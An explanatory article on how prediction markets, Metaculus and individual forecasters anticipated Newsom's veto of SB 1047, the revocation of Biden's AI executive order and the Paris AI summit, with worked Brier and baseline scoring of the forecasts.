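# How forecasters and prediction markets anticipated the 2024–2025 AI governance reversals

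## The three decisions and how forecasts of them are scored

Between September 2024 and February 2025, three decisions moved artificial intelligence (AI) policy away from the safety measures that governments began building in 2023. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. On 10 and 11 February 2025, an international summit in Paris, the successor to two meetings on AI safety, focused mostly on investment and adoption.

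Some people forecast these decisions by trading on prediction markets, where a contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so its price can be read roughly as a probability. Others entered estimates on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities without trading, or published predictions under their own names. The surviving record of these forecasts is good for the bill, moderate for the executive order and poor for Paris.

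### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training ("fine-tuning") a covered model, if that further training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

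Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The bill barred release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. From 2026 developers would have needed a yearly independent audit. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty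 could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, and the governor received it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he did neither, the bill would become a statute without his signature, under Article IV of Justia's *California Constitution*. The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote of each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

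Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a day before the deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not reject regulation, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might be warranted. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended.

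### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirements applied to companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, directed the Commerce Department to make these companies report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to report but did not need a licence.

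Much of the rest consisted of instructions to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The White House budget office had to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. By the end of 2024 the Biden administration could report that agencies had met nearly all their deadlines, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

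On Trump's first day in office, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Trump, 2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order was the 59th on the list, and the document gave no reason specific to AI for revoking it. That reason came three days later, on 23 January, in a separate order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), published on 31 January. The new order called for an action plan within 180 days to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of that goal. The revocation therefore ended the AI order at once, but the guidance and rules agencies had already issued under it had to be undone one by one.

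### The Paris summit

The series had begun at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and continued in Seoul in May 2024. France renamed its edition the AI Action Summit. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a marked change in scale and subject. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. France also announced €109 billion of investment commitments.

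Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a short declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform, do more about AI's environmental impact (without substantial commitments), and build a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. According to Caroli, safety had almost disappeared from the official documents.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, so their refusals cannot both be counted as opposition to safety. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked the text's multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

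The word "reversal" fits some of the three decisions better than others. Only the revocation undid a rule in force. The veto didn't change California law, since SB 1047 had never taken effect. The Paris summit repealed nothing, and Caroli notes that many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had kept them. The emphasis changed at the summit, but a change in emphasis is much harder to turn into a yes-or-no question.

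### Scoring a forecast

The simplest common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula for N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here fₜ is the probability given to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

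In September 2024, a forecaster who knew only how often Newsom vetoed bills could have used that base rate (the past frequency of similar events) to forecast whether he would veto SB 1047. He vetoed 15% of bills in 2023, according to CalMatters (2024), so the forecast would have been 15%. Newsom vetoed the bill, giving that forecast a score of (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If he had signed it, the 15% forecast would have scored 0.0225.

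Metaculus uses a logarithmic measure instead. Its baseline score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, compares a forecast with pure chance: a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question earns 0, a perfect one earns 100, and a forecast that does worse than chance goes negative. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, then

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

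The 15% forecast of a veto scores −174 by this measure, compared with an average of +13 across all resolved yes-or-no questions on the site up to November 2023.

| Probability given to a veto | Brier, if veto | Baseline, if veto | Brier, if no veto | Baseline, if no veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | −174 | 0.02 | +77 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.09 | +49 | 0.49 | −74 |
| 90% | 0.01 | +85 | 0.81 | −232 |
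| 99% | 0.0001 | +99 | 0.98 | −564 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 80% and says so expects a baseline score of +28, but only +21 if they exaggerate to 90%. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% for an outcome that doesn't happen adds 0.17 to a Brier score but takes another 332 points off a baseline score.

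### Prices and probabilities

A market price has to be interpreted as a probability before anyone can score it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Newsom vetoes the bill sells for 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a veto at 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. In a busy market, the price should settle near the traders' collective estimate.

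A market price can differ from the probability of an event for several reasons. Fees reduce small profits, a handful of traders may lack the money or interest to correct a mistake, and some people buy as a hedge or out of loyalty. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, they will also pay only about 95 cents today for a certain dollar in a year's time. That effect is negligible on a three-week question like the veto but grows over longer periods, and *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists discouraging long-term questions among the drawbacks of judging forecasters by profit. On a play-money market such as Manifold, where traders mainly stake a site currency, a mistake costs little cash. Scoring a price as if it were a probability is a reasonable convention, but part of any error may come from the market's mechanics.

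### Dates and wording

Forecasts get easier as the event approaches, so a score means little without the date of the forecast. The executive order is the clearest case, because whether it was revoked depended on the November 2024 election. In October, a forecaster might have given Trump a 50% chance of winning, a 90% chance of revoking the order if he won, and Kamala Harris no chance of revoking it. Her overall forecast of revocation would have been 45%, for a Brier score of 0.30. The morning after the election, it would have been 90%, for a score of 0.01. The 90% is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens, and it was the same in both months.

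Metaculus deals with this by averaging a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. A perfect forecast of the revocation would therefore have earned only about 5 points out of 100 on a question that opened on 1 January 2025 and was due to close at the end of the year. The current Metaculus *Scores FAQ* also describes a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. This score is better for comparing sources, provided the same moment is used for each.

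Wording can matter as much as timing. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast question came true. If Newsom had let the deadline pass without signing or vetoing SB 1047, it would have become law without his signature. The answer to "Will Newsom sign SB 1047?" would then have been no, and the answer to "Will SB 1047 become law?" would have been yes. A forecaster who thought this likely should have given the two questions different probabilities. After the veto, the second question could in principle have stayed open until the time for an override ran out.

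The revocation is easier to settle because Trump's letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms it. Still, Trump signed his order on 20 January and the Federal Register did not publish it until 28 January, so a question that required publication within his first week would have resolved no. A question about whether the revoked order's policies would end would have needed criteria for the agency guidance that remained in effect. For Paris, "Will the United States sign the declaration?" has a clear answer, but "Will the summit turn away from safety?" can't be scored without criteria for what counts as turning away.

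### What one outcome can show

The veto is modest evidence for the 70% forecast over the 15% forecast, because it was about 4.7 times as probable under the former. It does not prove that 15% was the wrong number in early September or that 70% was the right one, since events with a 15% probability happen about one time in seven. Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

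Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be tested, but it takes far more than three decisions. Suppose two forecasters each give a set of events a 70% chance, and the events happen 70% of the time for one and 60% for the other. Telling them apart at the usual standard of two standard errors takes roughly 84 independent questions.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known, compounds the problem of a small sample. Wiley's alert on the revocation, dated two days after the event, opens with "As expected". Wiley may well have expected it, since Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). But the phrase gives no probability and appeared after the outcome was public, so nobody can score it. The same caution applies to the base rate for vetoes.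 Newsom's 2024 rate, nearly 16%, was not final until the signing deadline had passed, so a forecaster working in early September could use only rates from earlier years, such as 15% in 2023 or less than 8% in 2021.

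## Market prices on whether Newsom would sign SB 1047

People could bet on SB 1047 almost from the start. Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. That month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and became one of the bill's most persistent defenders, went through it section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* and mentioned that he had opened a market on whether it would become law. The market, Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, ran until the day of the veto and drew 103 traders. Dated prices begin only at the end of August, so it is unclear how the odds moved during the bill's first six months.

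The Senate passed a first version of SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August Wiener cut the bill back on advice from industry, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. By the end of the month the amended bill had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante in the European legal newsletter IRIS. Mowshowitz had already written in August, in *AI #78*, that the outcome depended on Newsom, that California's legislature never overrides a veto, and that Newsom wasn't telling anyone what he would do.

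### From better than even to one in five

Around 30 August, a contract on SB 1047 becoming law cost about 57 cents on Polymarket, where traders bet with a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Both houses had just passed the bill, so the price was almost entirely a forecast of Newsom's decision. Total trading volume to date was only $16,204. Others following the bill were about as unsure. Before the decision, one of them started a forum thread titled *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, and a participant replied that a Manifold market was the only evidence they had seen for a figure above the governor's usual veto rate.

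By 17 September the Polymarket price had fallen 11 points, to 46%. The market was small enough that a few sellers could have caused the drop, so it may not reflect the lobbying of early September.

That afternoon Newsom appeared on stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) reported that he said he wanted regulation that supported risk-taking but not recklessness, and that this was hard with SB 1047 because of "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he also said California dominated the field and he did not want to lose that. He said he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

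The Polymarket price fell from 46% to 20% that day, according to figures Mowshowitz gave after the veto. He gave no times, so some of the fall may have come before Newsom spoke. Still, a drop that large on the day of the governor's most revealing public comment is unlikely to be a coincidence, and no other price movement on the bill has so clear a cause.

Manifold's traders held much the same view three days later. In a copy dated 20 September, the market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without his signature. Three related markets on the site were at 26% for the bill becoming law, 75% for a veto, and 23% on a copy of the Metaculus question about enactment.

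Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. The last Polymarket trades put the chance of enactment at 0.1% or 0.2%, and the final Metaculus forecast was 1%, but these came after the veto was in the news, so the table leaves them out. It scores each earlier price as a forecast of enactment, with the outcome counted as 0.

| Date in 2024 | Market | Chance of enactment | Brier score | Baseline score |
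|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 August | Polymarket | 57% | 0.325 | −22 |
| 17 September, before the fall | Polymarket | 46% | 0.212 | +11 |
| 17 September, after the fall | Polymarket | 20% | 0.040 | +68 |
| 20 September | Manifold, signed or unsigned law | 23% | 0.053 | +62 |
| 20 September | Manifold, becomes law | 26% | 0.068 | +57 |
| 20 September | Manifold, not vetoed | 25% | 0.063 | +58 |
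| 20 September | Manifold, copy of the Metaculus question | 23% | 0.053 | +62 |

The August price scored worse than a coin flip (0.25) but much better than a forecast based only on Newsom's 2023 veto rate. The four Manifold rows should count as about one forecast, because they come from one site on one day and probably from many of the same people.

The three published prices aren't enough to score Polymarket over the whole month, which would require the price on every day, weighted equally. Polymarket trades are recorded publicly on a blockchain, so somebody could reconstruct the daily prices. A market that stayed at 55% until 17 September would look the same in this table as one that stayed at 35% for most of that time and then briefly rose to 46%, though the second market's prices would have been much more accurate forecasts.

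### What each market counted as yes

The prices answer slightly different questions. On Polymarket, Yes won if SB 1047 became law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 30 September, whatever the route, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Metaculus wanted a signature. Its criteria, copied in Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, required the legislature to pass the bill and the governor to sign it before 1 October. An unsigned law would therefore have meant No on Metaculus and probably Yes on Polymarket. (Only probably, because Newsom had until the end of 30 September, and Polymarket's cutoff fell a minute before midnight.)

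Polymarket's rules also kept the market open after a veto in case the legislature overrode it, but this added almost nothing to the price. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) called an override unusual and a major hurdle. The Assembly had given the bill 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds of its 80 seats needed for an override. Since the veto came on the 29th, the legislature would also have had to act within about a day.

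The possibility of an unsigned law mattered more. Manifold's traders gave it 6% on 20 September. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question required a signature, so it should have traded about 6 points below a question that accepted any route, or near 17%. Instead it stood at 23%, exactly the sum of the "sign" and "unsigned" options on the three-way market. Most likely, people read the word "enacted" in the title and didn't read the criteria.

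That gap was a small arbitrage opportunity. A trader could have bought No on the Metaculus copy for 77 and "Sign" on the three-way market for 17, paying 94 in total. Exactly one of the two contracts was certain to pay 100. The profit would have shrunk as the trader bought, because purchases move prices quickly in small markets (the three-way market had 35 traders and the Metaculus copy ended with 28).

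A market's wording could also make its price nearly useless as a forecast of Newsom's decision. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024) was about whether the bill would become law with a "kill switch" requirement, which the market's creator took to mean that developers must be able to shut down copies of a model they no longer controlled. The amended bill contained no such duty, and a commenter argued that no version ever had. On 23 August the creator confirmed that he would resolve the market No if the duty was absent, so it would have resolved No even if Newsom had signed the bill. Anyone who averaged this market with the others would have counted a dispute over the bill's text as evidence of a likely veto.

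Mowshowitz's own market, by contrast, required only that a "substantively similar" bill become law. He promised to disregard lesser changes, so the August amendments were unlikely to affect the outcome unless he decided that they had gutted the bill. The market's price of 26% therefore mainly reflected how traders expected Newsom to decide, though they also had to guess how Mowshowitz would judge a borderline case.

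### The Metaculus score over eight weeks

For Metaculus there is no dated series of forecasts to set beside the prices, but there is a score. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) opened on 6 August, drew 118 forecasters and finished with a community baseline score of 19.9. Since Metaculus averages this score over a question's life, the one number covers nearly eight weeks. It can be turned back into a probability by asking what constant forecast would have earned it. If p is the probability given to No, then

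19.9 = 100 × (log₂ p + 1), so p = 2^(−0.801) ≈ 0.574

A forecaster who put 57% on No on the first day and never updated would have scored the same as the Metaculus community. That forecast implies a 43% chance of enactment, so its match with Polymarket's 57% for enactment in late August is a coincidence. The 19.9 is labeled as an ordinary score. If it were a spot score, the 57% would describe only 9 August, the spot-scoring time Metaculus set for this question.

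The 57% average probably reflects a long period of doubt followed by a short period of confidence. Suppose the Metaculus forecast stood at 77% for No from 17 September until the veto, as its copy on Manifold did on the 20th, and at 99% for the last day. The forecast for the first 42 days would then have scored only about as well as a constant 52% on No. If the late forecast was 85% instead of 77%, the early figure falls to 51%. Under either assumption, the forecasters were close to even odds for six weeks and earned most of their score after Newsom spoke.

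Early forecasts of enactment partly reflected doubt about whether the legislature would pass the bill, which the Assembly didn't do until 28 August. A forecaster who gave the legislature a 90% chance of passing it and Newsom a 55% chance of then letting it become law would have put enactment at 49.5%. Once both houses had passed it, the same forecaster would have moved to 55% without changing their view of Newsom. The Metaculus average therefore can't be compared directly with a market price from September.

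The score was somewhat above the site's average of +13 for yes-or-no questions. The community's peer score, which compares the combined forecast with those of the individual participants, was also positive, at 7.3. Pooling the estimates evidently helped a little, but it didn't give much warning before 17 September.

### How much money stood behind the prices

Polymarket's final volume was $554,000, from 519 traders and 3,360 transactions, by Struct's count, or about $165 a transaction. Only $16,204, or 3% of that volume, had been traded by around 30 August. One trader with a few thousand dollars could therefore have moved the 57% price a long way. The 20% price was probably harder to move, though it is unclear how much of the money arrived before 17 September.

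Volume also overstates how much thought went into the forecast. The last 25 entries in Struct's list are at 0.1 cents for Yes or 99.8 to 99.9 cents for No, and one account appears in ten of them. These traders were collecting the last fraction of a cent on a result they already knew. Their trades count towards the $554,000 just as bets from the first week of September do, when the outcome was in doubt.

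Traders on Manifold had even less at stake. By the end, Mowshowitz's market there accepted bets in "Sweepcash", a currency that gave traders a chance at cash prizes, as well as play money. But most of the incentive on the site was reputation, and on the day of the veto traders joked in the comments about their league standings.

When a thinly traded market moves sharply on a day with obvious news, the direction of the move is informative even if the price level is not, because the traders who set the old price could have left it there. Polymarket and Manifold were within 6 points of each other between 17 and 20 September, which makes their prices somewhat more credible because the two sites use different currencies and have partly different users. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since forecasters read each other's prices, as the forum participant with the Manifold market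 did. A price such as 20% probably deserves a margin of 5 or 10 points on either side, though that is a judgment the data can't settle.

### Was the veto obvious?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill since February, wrote afterwards that the veto was "obvious to everyone paying attention" and that the prediction markets had been "low-iq throughout", perhaps because there was too little trading. Mowshowitz quoted the remark and added in brackets that Ball meant obvious after the comment about a chilling effect. He then asked why, if the outcome was so clear, the people who saw it coming had not taken the "Free Money".

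With enactment trading at 20%, a No contract cost 80 cents and paid a dollar within two weeks, a return of 25%. A trader who was 95% sure of a veto would have expected to make 15 cents per contract, or 19% of the stake.

The missing bets are weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests. Polymarket was officially closed to American residents in 2024, after a 2022 settlement with the US regulator, and most of the people who followed Sacramento closely enough to find the veto obvious lived in the United States. A thin market also limits how much anyone can buy before the price moves against them. The 6-point gap between Manifold's two questions shows that traders there passed up profits even when taking them required no opinion about Newsom. Ball's own explanation, that there was too little trading, fits all of this quite well.

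The prices give less support to the rest of his charge. Those before 17 September were poor forecasts, and the late-August price put the chance of Newsom signing above 50%. But he had given no clear signal by then, and Ball's claim, as Mowshowitz reports it, is only that the veto became obvious later. From the day it supposedly became obvious, the price was 20%, so "low-iq throughout" is right only if 20% was far too high.

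How much too high the price was depends on how much a reasonable person should have read into the remark. The fall from 46% to 20% implies that traders thought Newsom was about 3.4 times as likely to talk that way if he was going to veto the bill as if he was going to let it become law, because the odds of enactment fell from 46:54 to 20:80, a factor of about 3.4. For the price to fall from 46% to 5%, they would have had to think it about 16 times as likely.

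One conversation on a conference stage seems too little to have shown whether Newsom would sign. Governors often voice reservations about controversial bills they go on to sign, if only to placate opponents, and Newsom said that day that he was undecided. A week later, Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) still called the outcome unclear, though the firm's lawyers had professional reasons to follow the bill closely. In *AI #82*, Mowshowitz took Newsom's hints to mean that the governor was accepting some of the opponents' arguments, and kept trying to change the governor's mind. People who wanted the bill to pass may have been slow to expect a veto because of their hopes, but that would not explain the law firm's uncertainty.

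The veto also provides hardly any evidence for a 95% forecast of a veto over an 80% one, since it was only about 1.2 times as probable under the first. Ball may still have been right that the true figure was 95%, but on the numbers available, a 20% chance of signing looks like a sensible price in a small market, perhaps a little high.

### The share-price check

The argument about free money came out of Mowshowitz's attempt to test whether SB 1047 had ever threatened the AI industry as its opponents claimed. If it had, he reasoned, shares of companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen when Newsom vetoed the bill. They didn't rise noticeably on Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. One possible explanation was that investors had long expected the veto and had already priced it in. As evidence against this, Mowshowitz cited the prediction markets,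 where prices had still implied some chance that Newsom would sign.

He also looked at 17 September, when the Polymarket price more than halved but share prices showed no unusual movement. He concluded that the market reaction, especially Nvidia's, was incompatible with the bill having a substantial effect on the industry as a whole. He allowed that Google and Microsoft might have gained from rules that bound only a few large companies, and that Meta's investors might have welcomed limits on its open models. But Nvidia sells chips to everybody, so any large drop in AI development would have hurt it.

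Share prices on 17 September cannot show how investors reacted to Newsom's talk. It was due to start at 3 p.m. in San Francisco, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024). That is 6 p.m. in New York, two hours after the stock exchanges close. Polymarket trades around the clock and could react the same evening, while share trading was limited to light after-hours dealing. On 18 September, the next full trading day, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point, which would have obscured the effect of almost anything Newsom had said about the AI bill.

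The Monday after the veto is a better test, though Mowshowitz notes a complication of his own. Storm damage at Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies much of the very pure quartz used in making semiconductors, was worrying chip investors at the same time. The news of the veto had at least reached everyone, since Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported it at 6:26 p.m. Eastern time on the Sunday. (Ball suspected that Newsom had picked the hours of a San Francisco 49ers football game to keep it quiet.)

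News about a bill should move a company's share price by roughly the change in the probability of enactment multiplied by the loss enactment would cause. Suppose SB 1047 would have taken 5% off Nvidia's value, an enormous loss for one state law to cause. If the chance of enactment was still 20% before the veto, the veto should have raised the shares by 1%. The 26-point fall in that chance on 17 September should have raised them by only 1.3%. Nvidia's shares often moved by more than 2% in a day in 2024 without an agreed explanation, so an effect of that size would have been indistinguishable from ordinary daily movements.

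The flat share prices count against the most alarming claims. If the law had threatened a fifth of Nvidia's value, the shares should have jumped about 4% on the Monday after the veto, which would have been hard to miss even allowing for Spruce Pine. But on 17 September Newsom said he was worried about open-source developers, most of whom, like most start-ups, have no listed shares.

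## How individual forecasters reasoned about the veto

Several forecasters explained their reasoning before Newsom decided, in the forum thread about why people put the chance of a veto near 50%. The thread must date from after 28 August 2024, because one reply cites No votes cast in the Assembly that day. It almost certainly predates 17 September, when the market odds moved sharply towards a veto and no longer matched the 50% in the thread's title.

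The person who opened the thread started from Newsom's usual veto rate of about 15%. They allowed that controversial bills might fare worse, but doubted that SB 1047 was very controversial among California politicians. They then tagged the three traders with the largest No positions on Manifold, including Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda evidently wrote the reply that put the chance of a veto at about 80%, since another commenter called that view "Neel's". That commenter mostly agreed with Nanda's reasoning but settled on about 60% all things considered, and described their own Manifold bet as largely an emotional hedge.

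An "all things considered" forecast usually gives some weight to what other people think. If the second commenter would also have estimated 80% from their own reasoning alone, and the market price was 50%, then a forecast of 60% gives one-third of the weight to that reasoning and two-thirds to the market.

Readers can check some of the facts behind a forecaster's reasons without waiting for the outcome, which they can't do with a market price.

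### What the base rate was

The 15% figure was accurate. Newsom vetoed 189 of 1,206 bills in 2024, close to his rate the year before, according to Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Briefs*. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who compiles these figures, put the ten-year average at 15% in *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (2024). Capitol Weekly reported a slightly lower rate for 2025.

| Year | Bills vetoed | Veto rate |
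|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | under 8% |
| 2022 | – | about 15% |
| 2023 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 123 | 13.4% |

The veto rate changes somewhat with the reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. CalMatters (2024) counted 183 vetoes among the nearly 1,000 bills that Newsom acted on after the legislature adjourned on 31 August, or 18%. That leaves about six vetoes among the 200 or so bills he had acted on earlier in the year. SB 1047 reached him in September, so 18% is the better starting point. Jefferson Public Radio's *Gavin Newsom is vetoing 1 of every 5 bills. Here's why* (2024) reported that he had vetoed 102 of about 560 bills between adjournment and 27 September, so a forecaster could have known the rate in time. The chamber where a bill started made no difference, as he vetoed just under 16% of the year's bills from each.

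The veto rate is lower if we exclude vetoes that cited the state budget, which are less relevant because SB 1047 was not mainly a spending bill. Newsom cited the budget in about 40% of his 2024 vetoes, and the rest amounted to only 9% or 10% of all the bills he received.

### Contested technology bills

For contested technology bills, a forecaster has to work out the veto rate from individual bills. *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported that Newsom vetoed two bills on autonomous vehicles on the same weekend as SB 1047, and a similar bill on driverless trucks in 2023. He also vetoed a bill to require speed-warning systems in new cars and one to stop state agencies from replacing call-centre workers with AI. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that he signed bills on disclosing AI training data and watermarking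 AI-generated content. CalMatters mentioned at the end of September that he had also approved a ban on knowingly showing addictive online content to minors.

That makes five vetoes in eight bills, or 63%, excluding SB 1047. But four of the vetoed bills had union backing or protected jobs, and setting those aside as labour disputes would leave one veto in four, or 25%. The sample is too small and selective to support either percentage, since it includes only the bills that reporters and analysts happened to mention. Only the 2023 veto was known at the beginning of September 2024.

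An estimate should rise from 15% to 80% only if the features that set SB 1047 apart are about 23 times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones. A rise to 60% requires a ratio of 8.5. Nanda's forecast implied that Newsom would veto about eight of every ten equally contested bills that reached him.

### The Democratic No votes

The second commenter suggested judging how contested SB 1047 was by its Democratic opposition. They bet that more Democrats had opposed it than almost any other bill to reach Newsom's desk, though they said they hadn't checked. They cited seven No votes and a number of members who had not voted, which they considered a polite way of voting No.

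The count of seven was right. The roll call in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 16 members who voted No, including seven Democrats. Another 13 members, also including seven Democrats, attended that day but recorded no vote on SB 1047. They were probably present for the vote, because all 13 voted on the bills immediately before and after it. In total, 14 of the 60 Democrats who attended that day (23%) did not vote for the bill.

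Democratic legislators in California voted No or didn't vote unusually often on SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) analyzed more than a million votes since 2017 and found that Democrats voted No less than 1% of the time and had no recorded vote 4.5% of the time. On SB 1047, both figures were close to 12%. Bill Essayli, a Republican assemblyman, told CalMatters that not voting was "a polite 'no'". So the person who started the thread was probably wrong to think the bill had caused little controversy among the state's politicians.

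It is unclear whether Democratic dissent makes a veto more likely. On the same day, the Assembly passed a bill to regulate pharmacy middlemen by 70 votes to none, and Newsom also vetoed that bill. He vetoed another bill, on home loans for undocumented immigrants, that only one Assembly Democrat had opposed. A proper test would compare veto rates across all 1,206 bills by the number of Democratic No votes. Nobody in the thread tried this, although the votes are public.

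### Pelosi and the presidency

Nanda argued mainly that Newsom had little to gain by signing the bill and would not want to anger the big technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who had come out against it. The person who started the thread asked why these pressures had not stopped the legislature. Pelosi had announced her opposition late, but members of at least one chamber could still have changed their votes.

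Nanda replied that few people notice how an individual legislator votes, whereas Newsom would be personally responsible for the decision. Nanda also believed that Newsom wanted to be president and therefore cared more about national opinion, while state legislators may have resented Pelosi's interference.

Another participant was less sure. Newsom seemed friendly to the technology industry, but he had also promoted a "data dividend", a plan for companies to give Californians some of the money they make from personal data. And Pelosi would be 88 by the next presidential election, so her goodwill might not be worth much to him by then.

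One commenter believed that Pelosi had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, her opposition was striking, but forecasters had no earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate. They could only judge how much her opinion mattered to Newsom.

Ambition could also have been a reason to sign. A presidential candidate may not want to look soft on big technology companies, and in a University of Southern California poll that Korte and Gardiner published the day after the veto, about 57% of likely voters supported the bill and 15% opposed it. Supporters had been citing internal polls with similar results for months. An argument from incentives that can justify either decision deserves less than 80% confidence, unless the forecaster has a good reason to think that one pressure was much stronger.

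The veto did not show that Nanda was right about Newsom's motives. Newsom's official explanation was about policy. Micheli told CalMatters that political considerations can affect whether a governor signs a bill, but estimated that this happens with only a small number of bills. SB 1047 may have been one of them, or Nanda may have given a good probability for partly mistaken reasons.

### The case for a signature

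The evidence that some people expected Newsom to sign comes mainly from anonymous bets, such as those that made enactment the more likely outcome on Polymarket in late August. Their expectation was reasonable, since Newsom signed about 85% of the bills he received and the August amendments had won over some of the industry. The Letter Two (2024), a technology newsletter, reported on 13 September that Elon Musk supported the bill. It also quoted a letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he still had concerns.

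Forecasters could read the bill's arrival on Newsom's desk as a hint that he would sign it. In August Mowshowitz argued that if the governor opposed SB 1047 and let this be known, the legislature probably wouldn't send it to him. Newsom gave no such signal, as Wiener complained after the veto. But a governor who wants to keep his options open will also stay quiet, so his silence was only weak evidence that he would sign.

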